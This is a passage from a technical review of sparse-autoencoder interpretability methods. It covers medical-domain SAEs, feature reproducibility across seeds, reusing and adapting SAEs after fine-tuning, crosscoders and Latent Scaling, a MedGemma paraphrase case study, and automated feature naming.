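### An SAE trained on medical questions

O'Neill and colleagues argued for narrow training text in medicine. About 94% of their 195,000 examples came from MedMCQA, a dataset of medical entrance exam questions, and the rest came from five other public datasets. They put every example into the same format so that the SAE would not need many features for text layout. Because the models were general-purpose, the features cannot show what medical fine-tuning adds.

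The medical SAEs came in two widths for the 2-billion-parameter model (16,384 and 65,536 features) and seven for the 9-billion-parameter model (from 16,384 to about a million). The baseline was Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs trained on general text for the Gemma-2 models. At every level of sparsity, the medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope's. (The paper doesn't say whether this difference is relative or in percentage points.) Their loss recovered was also higher. Neither group showed much shrinkage, so shrinkage does not explain the gap.

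To test the features' meanings, the researchers had a language model name each feature and then scored the name. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, reflects how well the name predicts which passages activate the feature. The paper gives these examples, among others:

| Medical SAE | F1 | Gemma Scope SAE | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious mononucleosis | 1.00 | "Get" and its variations | 0.99 |
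| Femur in orthopaedic injuries | 1.00 | "Used" and its variations | 0.99 |
| Negation or lack of association | 0.97 | The term "often" | 0.98 |
| "Lapse" | 0.97 | Statistical measures | 0.97 |
| Taste sensations | 0.94 | "A" and "an" | 0.94 |
| Atria and ventricles | 0.93 | Images in medical contexts | 0.91 |

The features in the left half are more useful to a doctor, but their F1 scores are about the same as those on the right. A high score means the name predicts when the feature fires, and "often" is an easy name to apply. The "lapse" feature fires on prolapse of a heart valve and of the uterus, so it may well be responding to a string of letters. Even the perfect score for mononucleosis leaves some doubt, because both example passages contain the word "mononucleosis" and so can't show whether the feature would fire on a description of a patient who has the symptoms but no diagnosis yet.

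### Was the comparison fair?

The only evaluation text O'Neill and colleagues name is the medical question set. Their interpretability tests used 49 million tokens of it, about as many as the training did, and they describe no held-out portion. In the study of the chat model, the Pile SAE was the worse of the two SAEs on chat text and the better one on the Pile. O'Neill and colleagues tested only on the type of text their own SAE was trained on, where it had the advantage. Their result is still useful for interpreting how a model processes medical questions, but it doesn't show that narrow training gives better features in general. Without tests on new text, it's hard to tell how much of the gain would carry over to other exam questions, let alone to hospital notes.

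The widths also differ in the interpretability comparison, where the medical SAE had about 65,000 features and the Gemma Scope SAE about 32,000. A dictionary twice as wide has room for more specific features, which may be easier to name. Some of the difference in specificity could therefore come from width rather than training text.

The pipeline also scored at most 1,000 features per SAE and skipped any with fewer than 250 activating examples, so the tests left out the features that would be most interesting in a rare disease. The paper does not explain how the features in its tables were chosen.

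The paper's discussion cites "steering evaluations" as showing that the medical features give more precise control over the model's behaviour, and its abstract mentions human evaluations of the features. However, the paper reports no steering experiments or human ratings. It therefore provides no evidence that these features affect the model's output, and its evidence about their meaning comes from automated scores.

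### What the reconstruction error reveals

O'Neill and colleagues also argued that a medical SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires. They based this on a method from *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024). "Dark matter" is the part of an activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, $e = h - \hat h$. The method tests how much of this error a linear function of the activation can predict.

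A small example shows why linearly predictable error might reveal missing features. Suppose kidney failure lies along (1, 0) and anaemia along (0, 1), and the dictionary has only the kidney failure feature. For an activation $(a, b)$, the SAE returns $(a, 0)$ and the error is $(0, b)$. A linear function that keeps the second number and drops the first predicts this error perfectly. Now suppose the dictionary has both features, but the kidney failure feature only fires above 0.5. An activation of (0.3, 0) gives an error of (0.3, 0), while (1.9, 0) gives no error. No linear function can match an error that grows with the activation and then drops to zero. Error that isn't linearly predictable therefore suggests that the SAE is handling its existing features badly.

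To measure this, Engels and colleagues fitted the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the activation, and then calculated how much variance remained unexplained after adding the prediction to the reconstruction:

$$B^* = \arg\min_B \; \mathbb{E}\,\|e - Bh\|^2, \qquad \text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(h,\; \hat h + B^* h\big)$$

$R^2$ is the share of a target's variance that a prediction reproduces. $B$ was fitted on 150,000 activations and tested on another 97,000, using SAEs for Gemma-2 and Llama 3.1. The regression predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The predictable share fell as dictionaries got wider, as expected if the new features captured what narrower dictionaries missed. But in the middle layers of the Gemma models, the part of the error measured by $\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}$ stayed roughly constant as width increased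 at a fixed L0.

Shrinkage can also make an SAE's error predictable, even when no feature is missing. For example, an SAE that returned exactly 90% of every activation $h$ would have a perfectly predictable error of $0.1h$. Engels and colleagues tested for shrinkage, which would make the predicted error point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. They found a similarity of about 0.5. They could not rule out that predictable error also comes from a *dense* component, a part of the activation that is present on nearly every token and that a sparse code cannot capture.

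O'Neill and colleagues ran the same regressions at layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B. The medical SAEs had less linearly predictable error and a higher $\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}$ than the Gemma Scope SAEs. This is consistent with medical training text adding medical directions that general training leaves out, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that the dictionary is complete.

The main problem is that rare concepts barely affect the regression or the variance explained. Suppose that each of a thousand diseases appears in one token out of 10,000, and that when a disease appears, it contributes a quarter of the squared length of a typical activation. If the diseases' directions are perpendicular, a dictionary that lacks all thousand loses only 2.5% of the variance.

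A missing concept can also end up in the unpredictable part of the error. If its direction overlaps with directions the SAE has learned, no linear function can separate them fully. Engels and colleagues acknowledge this, and their method did not work as expected in a test on sums of random directions.

O'Neill and colleagues also misinterpret the higher $\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}$ as a smaller nonlinear remainder. This measure is the remainder's share of the variance in the whole activation, so a higher value means a larger remainder. The total error can shrink while its nonlinear part grows. For example, if a general SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained and a linear function predicts 65% of that, the nonlinear part is 10.5% of the variance. If a medical SAE leaves 15% and a linear function predicts 20% of that, the nonlinear part is 12%. When Engels and colleagues inserted reconstructions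 into the model, both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error made its predictions worse, roughly in proportion to their size.

### Two runs on the same text

Two SAEs trained on the same model and the same text can learn different features, because training starts from random weights that depend on a number called the *seed*. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs that differed only in their seed. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the output of a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

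An SAE's features have no natural order, so comparing two dictionaries requires first pairing their features. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder's weights and once on the decoder's directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A value of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, which is close for a space with hundreds of dimensions but far from identical.

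By this definition, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. A larger pair, trained on Llama 3 8B with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. The share of features with a match rose slowly as more runs were added. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no match in the other eight.

The unmatched features had lower interpretability scores on average, but many scored well, so each run misses some features that a person could name. One unmatched feature, which scored 0.87, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to short strings inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10.

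Overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose used wider dictionaries or allowed more active features per token, and it rose with longer training. It was also higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. This may explain why earlier studies, which used smaller L1 dictionaries on GPT-2, found that over 90% of features were shared. Google's team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so overlap between those SAEs is weaker evidence than it seems.

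### Which features come back

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report less discouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with different seeds on the residual stream of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few in between. The 75% is not directly comparable with the lower figures for Pythia and Llama, because the GPT-2 dictionaries were narrower, the model was different, and a match did not require the encoders to agree.

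The researchers classed features that reappeared in at least 95% of runs as *stable* and those that reappeared in at most 5% as *unstable*. Unstable features fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens against 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Automatic descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, against 11% for stable features. Descriptions of stable features more often concerned phrases and broader meanings.

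Different runs found different unstable features, but together the directions of these features covered much the same region of the activation space. For example, one run might learn the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another might learn (0.67, 0.67, −0.33), (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67) and (0.67, −0.33, 0.67). The directions within each set are perpendicular, and both sets span the same space. But no direction in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any in the other, so all of them count as unmatched. If a model represents the severity, duration and cause of a kidney disease in one shared region, two SAEs could divide that region differently without either being wrong.

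To make features more stable, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, started a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had more stable features. Some of its features moved towards less stable directions during this training, which suggests that those directions are useful for reconstruction. Other groups they cite have tied feature directions to points in the data, combined whole SAEs, or trained on text generated by the model itself. Chen and colleagues' method, which controls how often each feature fires, also improves agreement between runs.

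### What an audit can claim about one feature

Suppose an auditor of a diagnostic model reports that feature 4,312, labeled "acute kidney failure", fired on a patient's notes. Anyone with the same model and SAE can reproduce this result, because both are fixed after training. The seed matters if the auditor also claims that the model itself has a unit for acute kidney failure. An SAE trained on the same model with a different seed might have no such feature, or might split the same information between one feature for abnormal blood tests and another for dialysis.

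When no feature for a concept fires, the result is even harder to interpret than when one does. If no kidney failure feature fires, the model may not have used the condition, or the dictionary may lack the concept because it was rare in the training text or because this training run missed it by chance. Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn against treating an inactive feature as evidence that the information is absent. Auditors should therefore not conclude that a model doesn't use a patient's race or insurance status just because no feature with that name fired.

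The auditor can check a feature that did fire by training a few more SAEs with different seeds and counting how many of them contain it. If a feature reappears in 95% of runs, it has a 98.6% chance of turning up in at least three of four new SAEs. If it reappears in 5% of runs, the chance is about 0.05%. The auditor could report this count next to the feature's name, along with the text used to train the SAE. The check is most important for rare conditions, since infrequent features were less likely to reappear in the GPT-2 experiments. These features have a small average effect on general text, but one of them could still matter to a particular diagnosis.

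Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature's reappearance across runs does not show that its name is right, since a feature for the letters "lapse" could reappear every time under the wrong name. Extra seeds also don't fill gaps in the training text. If the exam questions never mention a disease, five SAEs trained on them will probably all lack a feature for it, so the auditor also needs to count how often the relevant diagnoses appear there.

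## What fine-tuning does to the features of the original model

An auditor who wants to inspect a medical model often finds that the only published SAEs belong to the general model it came from. Fine-tuning has since changed the weights, and with them the activations, so the SAE now receives inputs that differ from its training data. There are four ways to deal with this:

- *Reuse* the original SAE as it is. This needs no training and every feature keeps its name, but the name may no longer fit.
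- *Adapt* the original SAE by training it a little further on the tuned model's activations. This is cheap and preserves the numbering of the features, though any of them may drift away from its old meaning.
- *Train a new SAE* on the tuned model. This costs the most per model, and the new features have no link to the old ones.
- *Train a crosscoder*, a single dictionary for both models. This requires running both models on the same text, and it can make an old concept look new.

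### When the old dictionary still fits

To reuse an SAE trained on the original model, a researcher freezes its weights and uses it to encode the tuned model's activations from the same layer. Before looking at any feature names, the researcher should check how well the SAE reconstructs these activations compared with those of the original model.

In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested whether SAEs trained on a base model also work on its chat version, using three small open models. The intact chat version of Mistral-7B had a next-token error of 1.70. Inserting reconstructions from the base model's SAE raised the error to 1.80, while reconstructions from an SAE trained on the chat model raised it to 1.78. The base model's SAE was almost as good by this measure, but it explained only 60.9% of the variance, against 69.2%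 for the chat model's SAE, and used 126 features per token instead of 101.

There were two exceptions. The SAEs badly reconstructed a few activation vectors of unusual length, mostly at the beginning-of-text marker and at line breaks. These were less than 1% of the total, but their errors spread through the later layers, so the researchers left them out of the comparison. Transfer also failed altogether on the first version of Google's Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed far more than usual during chat tuning. A second LessWrong post, *Do sparse autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, found the same contrast between a fine-tuned Mistral-7B and a fine-tuned Gemma-2b, although some individual Gemma features still seemed to transfer.

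Newer work shows why this check needs more than one number. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied a published SAE to Gemma 3 1B before and after deleting the half of the model's weights with the smallest values. On the intact model, the SAE left 1.1% of the variance unexplained and used 11.4 features per token. After the deletion, it left 7.7% unexplained, which is still low, but used only 4.5 features per token. An auditor who looked only at the variance would not notice that the number of active features per token had fallen by more than half. Fine-tuning is different from deleting weights, but it could have the same effect.

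Kissane and colleagues ran their main comparison on the Pile, a dataset of general text. If medical fine-tuning mostly changes how a model processes clinical notes, testing on general text will overstate how well an SAE trained on the original model still works. The safest way to keep that SAE valid is to freeze the layers below it during fine-tuning, which a later section describes.

### How a small shift switches many features

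Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, reached a more worrying result about reuse. He took Gemma 3 1B in its instruction-tuned version and trained separate copies on four tasks. One was MultiNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. He then ran 100 held-out examples through the model before and after 2,000 training examples and compared the activations token by token. He also encoded both sets of activations with the same frozen SAE, from Google's Gemma Scope 2 collection, and compared the lists of feature strengths. For MultiNLI and the widest SAE, with about 262,000 features, the cosine similarities were:

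| Layer | Activations | SAE feature strengths |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

(The paper's introduction gives 0.900, 0.847 and 0.509 for the feature strengths. It names no dictionary width, and these figures match no row of the table for the widest SAE, so they may come from one of the two narrower SAEs he tested.)

Chopra concludes that the stable activations hide a large change in meaning, but a drop of this size can occur with very little change in what the model represents.

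Suppose the features for kidney failure, anaemia and sepsis have perpendicular directions, and each has a JumpReLU threshold of 1. Before fine-tuning, a token's scores on these features are 1.2, 1.1 and 0.9, respectively. After fine-tuning, they are 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1.

| | Kidney failure | Anaemia | Sepsis | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation before | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | |
| Activation after | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.988 |
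| SAE code before | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0 | |
| SAE code after | 1.2 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.543 |

The model's evidence for anaemia fell slightly and its evidence for sepsis rose slightly, but in the SAE code the anaemia feature turned off and the sepsis feature turned on. With hundreds of thousands of features, many scores are likely to be close to their thresholds, so a small shift in the activation can move some of them past the threshold.

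The two columns of Chopra's results also measure different things, the similarity between activations and the similarity between SAE codes. Activations often share a large constant part. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a similarity of 0.990, though they share only the 10. An SAE can absorb this constant part into its bias, so its features mainly reflect what varies. A real change may therefore have occurred despite the similarity of 0.960 between activations, and the similarity of 0.557 between codes may exaggerate a small change.

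The SAE may also fit the tuned model badly. If tuning rotates the anaemia direction by 30 degrees, an anaemia signal of strength 1.1 gives a score of 0.95 on the old feature, which is too low to activate it, even though the model represents anaemia as strongly as before. Chopra argues that any change in the codes must reflect a real shift, because the SAE was frozen. This shows that the activations changed, but not that the concepts did. He reports neither reconstruction error nor L0 on the tuned models, and has no control that moves the activations by the same distance in random directions. Either those metrics or the control would help to distinguish a change in the concepts from a worse fit.

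Chopra identified which features changed by computing the main directions in which tuning had moved the activations, shifting the original activations slightly along each, and counting the features that switched on or off. A language model then sorted the affected features into seven categories. At layer 22, features for computer code made up 40% of the MultiNLI group, although the task involves no code. One would expect this if a general shift switches on or off whichever features are near their thresholds.

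But that 40% is only four of ten features, because the method keeps the ten most frequently flipping features for each direction that passes his cutoff, and only one direction passed here. The same counting rule undermines his claim that safety training mostly affects early layers. His evidence is 30 flipped features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, which only means that three directions passed the cutoff at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

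*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports both fit and feature change for a model that matches images with text. After tuning, the original SAE left about 25% of the variance unexplained, and the feature overlap with the original model was 0.78. The tuned model mostly gave its old features new weights. However, the training method penalised adding or removing features, which partly explains this result.

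### Predicting the damage from a few features

In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on LIMO, a set of 817 mathematics problems with worked solutions, to find which features change most and what those features do. They applied the same SAE, with 28,672 features, to layer 25 before and after tuning. The 100 features that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change. Setting the most-changed features to zero quickly lowered the model's accuracy on mathematics, while zeroing random features did little.

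The change is strongly concentrated, with a quarter of it in a third of one percent of the features. But the other three quarters is spread over the rest of the dictionary, so this result contradicts Chopra's less directly than it might seem to.

More usefully, the researchers could predict many of these features without tuning the model. They put two worked solutions in the prompt before a new problem and recorded which features changed in response. Of the 100 features that changed most, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most after tuning. The expected overlap by chance is less than one feature.

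They then used the predicted set, $D$, to estimate which other subjects the tuning would affect. For each subject in MMLU-Pro, a broad exam benchmark, they added five worked examples to the prompt and measured how much the features in $D$ responded:

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}_{x} \sum_{j \in D} \big( f_j(\text{examples}, x) - f_j(x) \big)^2$$

Here $f_j(x)$ is the strength of feature $j$ on question $x$ alone, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over questions. A high score means the subject relies on features that mathematics tuning is likely to disturb. The correlation between the score and the actual size of the change in accuracy was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.81 for Llama 3 8B and 0.77 for Gemma 2 9B. Predicting the change directly from Qwen's raw activations gave a correlation of only 0.03.

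All these scores come from the original model, so the prediction doesn't depend on whether the SAE still fits after tuning. The 25% figure does depend on this, and Zhang and colleagues give no reconstruction error for the tuned model.

Narrow tuning can worsen a model's performance in other subjects, which matters for a hospital. After mathematics tuning, Qwen's performance fell by 9.8% on engineering questions, 2.9% on health questions and only 0.2% on law. The score predicts how large such a change will be, but not whether it will be a gain or a loss. When the team tuned Qwen on dialogues about men's mental health instead, the overlap was again 57 features and the correlation 0.71.

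These correlations are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. The team calculated the main ones on the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, and dropping the middle of a range tends to raise a correlation. The method also worked poorly for reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards instead of example answers. There, the worked examples pointed to the wrong features. When the researchers substituted the features that had actually changed, the correlation was strong again.

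### Adapting an SAE or starting again

Adaptation starts with the original SAE's weights and continues ordinary training on activations from the tuned model. Kissane and colleagues adapted their Mistral SAE on 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for an SAE trained from scratch. The adapted SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations about as well as the one trained from scratch, with fewer active features, and handled activations with unusually large norms, which the original had reconstructed poorly. They didn't test whether its features were as interpretable. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) proposes training an SAE on a small model and mapping its weights onto a larger one, which may similarly reduce the training needed.

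Adaptation keeps the order of the features, so a researcher can compare feature 500 before and after without having to find its partner. This is the basis of *stage-wise model diffing*, a method for comparing successive versions of a model that Bricken and others introduced in 2024. For each feature $i$, one computes the similarity between its old and new directions:

$$c_i = \cos\!\big(d_i^{\text{orig}},\, d_i^{\text{tuned}}\big)$$

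A value near 1 means that the direction stayed put. A low value suggests that training has given the feature a different job.

A low value can have other causes, though. If the original SAE learned from web text and the adapted one from clinical notes, the change in text alone could rotate a feature. To separate this effect from that of fine-tuning, a researcher can adapt two copies of the SAE on the same notes, one with activations from the original model and the other with activations from the tuned model. A feature that rotates only in the second copy is a better candidate for an effect of tuning. Even then, some features may rotate simply because training continued. Gerasimov and colleagues saw directions move during a brief retraining on an unchanged model.

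In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) applied the method to LLaVA-MORE, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that accepts images. They adapted published Llama SAEs using 50,000 image-question pairs. The adapted SAEs left 3.2% of the variance unexplained on average, compared with 5.0% for SAEs trained from random weights on the same number of tokens. When they trained and tested on text tokens alone, the unexplained variance was 0.5%. The feature directions learned from text also stayed close to the originals in every layer, while those learned from images rotated strongly in the early layers. For a medical model that reads X-rays, a good fit on the words of a question is therefore weak evidence of a good fit on the image.

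To find features that had taken on a visual role, the researchers kept those that responded to images and had a $c_i$ in the lowest quarter. About 5% of all features met both criteria. Because the cutoff is arbitrary, the 5% is a shortlist for inspection, not an estimate of how much of the dictionary tuning changed.

Training an SAE from scratch is the natural choice when the tuned model differs greatly from the original or no SAE exists. The SAE is trained in the usual way, on activations from the tuned model. Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga (2026), in *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, trained one this way for a small protein model they had tuned to predict the temperature at which nanobodies, a kind of small antibody, lose their shape. They had only 522 labelled sequences for tuning, but SAE training needs no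 labels, so they ran 100,000 unlabelled sequences through the tuned model and trained an SAE with 10,240 features on the activations.

It is hard to tell what tuning added by matching features between two SAEs. Paulo and Belrose's two SAEs for the same model shared only 42% of their features, so a similar overlap between an SAE for a general model and one for its medical version would not be evidence that medical tuning had done anything. Murakami and colleagues avoided matching features between models by comparing how strongly each model's features correlated with measured melting temperatures. A medical version of this test could compare how well each model's features track a diagnosis.

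### One dictionary for two models

A *crosscoder*, in the form that Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024 for comparing models, is an SAE trained on two models at once. A researcher runs the same text through the original and the tuned model and records both activations for each token. The encoder turns the pair into one list of feature strengths, $f_j$. The decoder then has two directions per feature, one for each model:

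$$\hat h^{\text{orig}} = b^{\text{orig}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{orig}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{tuned}} = b^{\text{tuned}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{tuned}}$$

Unlike in an ordinary SAE, the lengths of the directions are free to vary, and they carry the information about what changed. If a concept matters in both models, both of its directions need some length. If only the tuned model has the concept, the original model's direction should shrink to nothing. Researchers compare the lengths with

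$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{tuned}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{orig}}\|}{\max\big(\|d_j^{\text{tuned}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{orig}}\|\big)}\right)$$

which is 1 for a feature that only the tuned model seems to have, about 0.5 for a shared feature, and 0 for one that only the original seems to have.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that a $\Delta_j$ of 1 can be an artifact. The original crosscoder used an L1 penalty of $\lambda \sum_j f_j\big(\|d_j^{\text{orig}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{tuned}}\|\big)$, which causes two kinds of error.

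One error, called *Complete Shrinkage*, makes a concept that both models represent look unique to the tuned model. Suppose sepsis has strength 0.4 in the original model and 1 in the tuned model, with $f$ and $\lambda$ both fixed at 1. For the tuned model, the loss is $(1 - c)^2 + c$, which is smallest at a length of $c = 0.5$. For the original, the loss is $(0.4 - b)^2 + b$, which is smallest at $b = 0$ because lengths can't be negative. The crosscoder therefore misses sepsis in the original model, and $\Delta_j$ is 1 even though tuning only amplified the concept.

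The other is *Latent Decoupling*. Suppose that both models represent sepsis equally, with strength 1. A single shared feature adds $1 + 1 = 2$ to the penalty. Two separate features, one for each model, also add 2 in total. The loss therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and the crosscoder's features may make it look as if the tuned model gained a sepsis feature while the original lost one. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which each feature seemed exclusive to one model but both pointed in exactly the same direction.

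Their test for these errors, *Latent Scaling*, goes back to the activations. It takes a feature that looks exclusive to the tuned model and finds the multiple of it that best fits the original model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{orig}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \big\|\beta f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|^2$$

The same calculation on the tuned model's activations gives $\beta_j^{\text{tuned}}$. A ratio $\beta_j^{\text{orig}} / \beta_j^{\text{tuned}}$ near 0 means that the feature is specific to the tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is $0.8/2 = 0.4$, so the original model also has the sepsis feature.

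To find out which error has occurred, the researchers repeat the calculation separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of each activation and on the part it failed to reconstruct. The missing concept is in the unreconstructed part after Complete Shrinkage, and in the reconstruction, where other features represent it, after Latent Decoupling.

Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using both web and chat text. The L1 version found 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model, but many of them showed one or both errors. They then replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which removes the pressure to shorten feature vectors. It also limits how many features can be active, so two separate sepsis features take up two places in that budget where a shared one takes up one. With BatchTopK, the features that looked exclusive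 to the chat model had almost no trace in the original. They included features for false information, personal questions and several triggers for refusal. Minder and colleagues report that these features account for part of the difference between the two models' predictions.

A corrected crosscoder can still mislead about clinical concepts, because each feature has a single activation strength shared by both models. Suppose the original model recognises kidney failure only by name, and the medically tuned model also recognises it from a creatinine value. On a note that contains only the value, the concept is active in the tuned model but not in the original. A shared feature cannot represent this difference, so the crosscoder would need an extra feature for the tuned model. Latent Scaling would confirm that the extra feature is specific to the tuned model, and an auditor could easily mistake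 it for a new concept when the model had only learned another way to detect kidney failure.

### Why a rephrased question changed MedGemma's answer

The clearest medical case of reuse concerns MedGemma 4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images. Medical models sometimes give contradictory answers when a doctor rewords a question about the same X-ray. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) measured this using 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. One language model paraphrased the questions, and a second discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, leaving 92,856 paraphrases. Across nine models, the rate at which rewording flipped the answer between yes and no ranged from 3% to 37%.

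To look for a cause, they selected 158 clear flips by MedGemma on Boston X-rays. They used a layer 17 Gemma Scope 2 SAE with about 16,000 features to encode the activation at the last token of each question and its paraphrase, then looked for the largest differences. Feature 3818 stood out, with activations of 280 or more for formal wordings such as "Is there evidence of" a condition and below 50 for casual ones such as "Can you see" it. The word "evidence" didn't explain this, because "Any evidence of X here?" gave only 68. "Is cardiomegaly present?" gave 312, and "Big heart?" gave 23.

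Sadanandan and Behzadan interpret it as a feature for formal phrasing that makes the model more reluctant to say yes. The interpretation is plausible, but it rests on a small set of prompts, and not all of their examples fit it. In one of the five flips they print, the model answered no to the casual question about a collapsed lung and yes to the formal version.

The causal test removed the change in this one feature from the paraphrase's activation:

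$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{para}} - \big(f_{3818}^{\text{para}} - f_{3818}^{\text{orig}}\big)\, d_{3818}$$

If the feature caused the flip, the edit should move the answer back. The researchers measured this by the margin between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". On average, the edit reversed 44.8% of the change in the margin (95% confidence interval 40.1% to 49.5%), and in 23 of the 158 cases the answer flipped back. The same edit on 158 questions without a flip barely moved the margin. This control is weaker than it looks because the size of the edit depends on how much the feature changed, and the feature may have hardly changed in questions without a flip.

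A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers set feature 3818 to zero for every question in a larger test:

| Boston X-rays, 4,407 questions | Flip rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma unchanged | 15.6% | 78.2% |
| Feature 3818 set to zero | 10.8% | 76.9% |
| Questions reworded to a fixed template | 12.4% | 77.6% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% |

Setting a different feature of similar strength to zero left the flip rate at 15.4%. On the Spanish X-rays, which had not been used to find the feature, zeroing it reduced flips from 42.4% to 33.8%. The model also became slightly more likely to change its answer when the researchers swapped the image, so it had not become more consistent by ignoring the X-ray. Still, rewording the questions achieved about two thirds of the benefit on the Boston images with a smaller loss of accuracy and without an SAE.

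Sadanandan and Behzadan describe their models inconsistently. They write that MedGemma 4B is built on Gemma 2 and that the SAE was trained on Gemma 2. But the SAE in their configuration is gemma-scope-2-4b-it, and the "2" is the edition of the SAE collection. According to Chopra, Gemma Scope 2 covers the Gemma 3 models, and Gemma 2 never came in a 4-billion-parameter size. Both the SAE and MedGemma 4B therefore almost certainly belong to the Gemma 3 family. If so, the pairing makes sense and only the description is wrong.

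Sadanandan and Behzadan report that the SAE leaves 0.54% of the variance unexplained with 77 active features per token, but they don't say whether they measured this on MedGemma or on the general model. If they used the general model, the figures don't show whether the SAE still fits after medical tuning. They also compare "feature 3818" across seven layers to argue that its effect peaks at layer 17, but they don't explain how they followed the feature from one layer to another. Features are normally numbered independently in each layer's SAE, so feature 3818 at layer 10 would be unrelated to feature 3818 at layer 17.

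The causal result doesn't depend much on how well the original model's SAE fits MedGemma, because the edit subtracts one direction from MedGemma's real activation and leaves everything else in place, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. If removing a direction changes MedGemma's answers, that direction plays a causal role in MedGemma, wherever it came from. The label "formal phrasing" is less certain, and formal phrasing isn't a clinical concept. The edit recovered between 40% and 48% of the margin for every type of finding, from an enlarged heart to a collapsed lung, so the feature seems to represent how a question is phrased rather than which finding it asks about. A general model would likely represent formality before any training on X-rays. Concepts that MedGemma learned from medical data would be a harder test of an SAE trained on the original model.

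## How features are named and how the names are tested

Training gives each feature a number, such as 3818, but no name. A person can read the texts that activate a feature and guess the concept, but a dictionary may hold a million features. Most researchers therefore use language models to write the names and then test them, a method called *automated interpretation*.

The test is whether a feature's name predicts which new texts will activate the feature. If a feature stands for acute kidney failure, a reader who knows only that name should be able to pick out those texts.

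### Writing a name

OpenAI researchers introduced the approach in 2023 for the neurons of GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted it to SAEs, and most of the studies below use their version. It has four steps:

1. Run a large body of text (here, 10 million tokens of web text) through the model and the SAE, and record where each feature fires.
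2. For each feature, pick 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which it fires.
3. Mark the tokens on which it fires and list the strength of each activation.
4. Show the snippets to a language model, in this case Llama 3.1 70B, and ask for a short description of what they share.

The choice of snippets in step 2 affects the name. For one feature, the strongest examples led to a name about buffers that separate or protect things. Examples from the whole range of activation strengths led to a broader name that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy. The broader name predicted the feature's activations with 93% accuracy, compared with 74% for the narrower one. So the feature was partly responding to the letters "buff", which the strongest examples did not show. But including weak activations can also lead to a worse name. Another feature got a clear name about food and leftovers from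 its strongest examples, with 89% accuracy. The full range led to a name about prepositions, with 54% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

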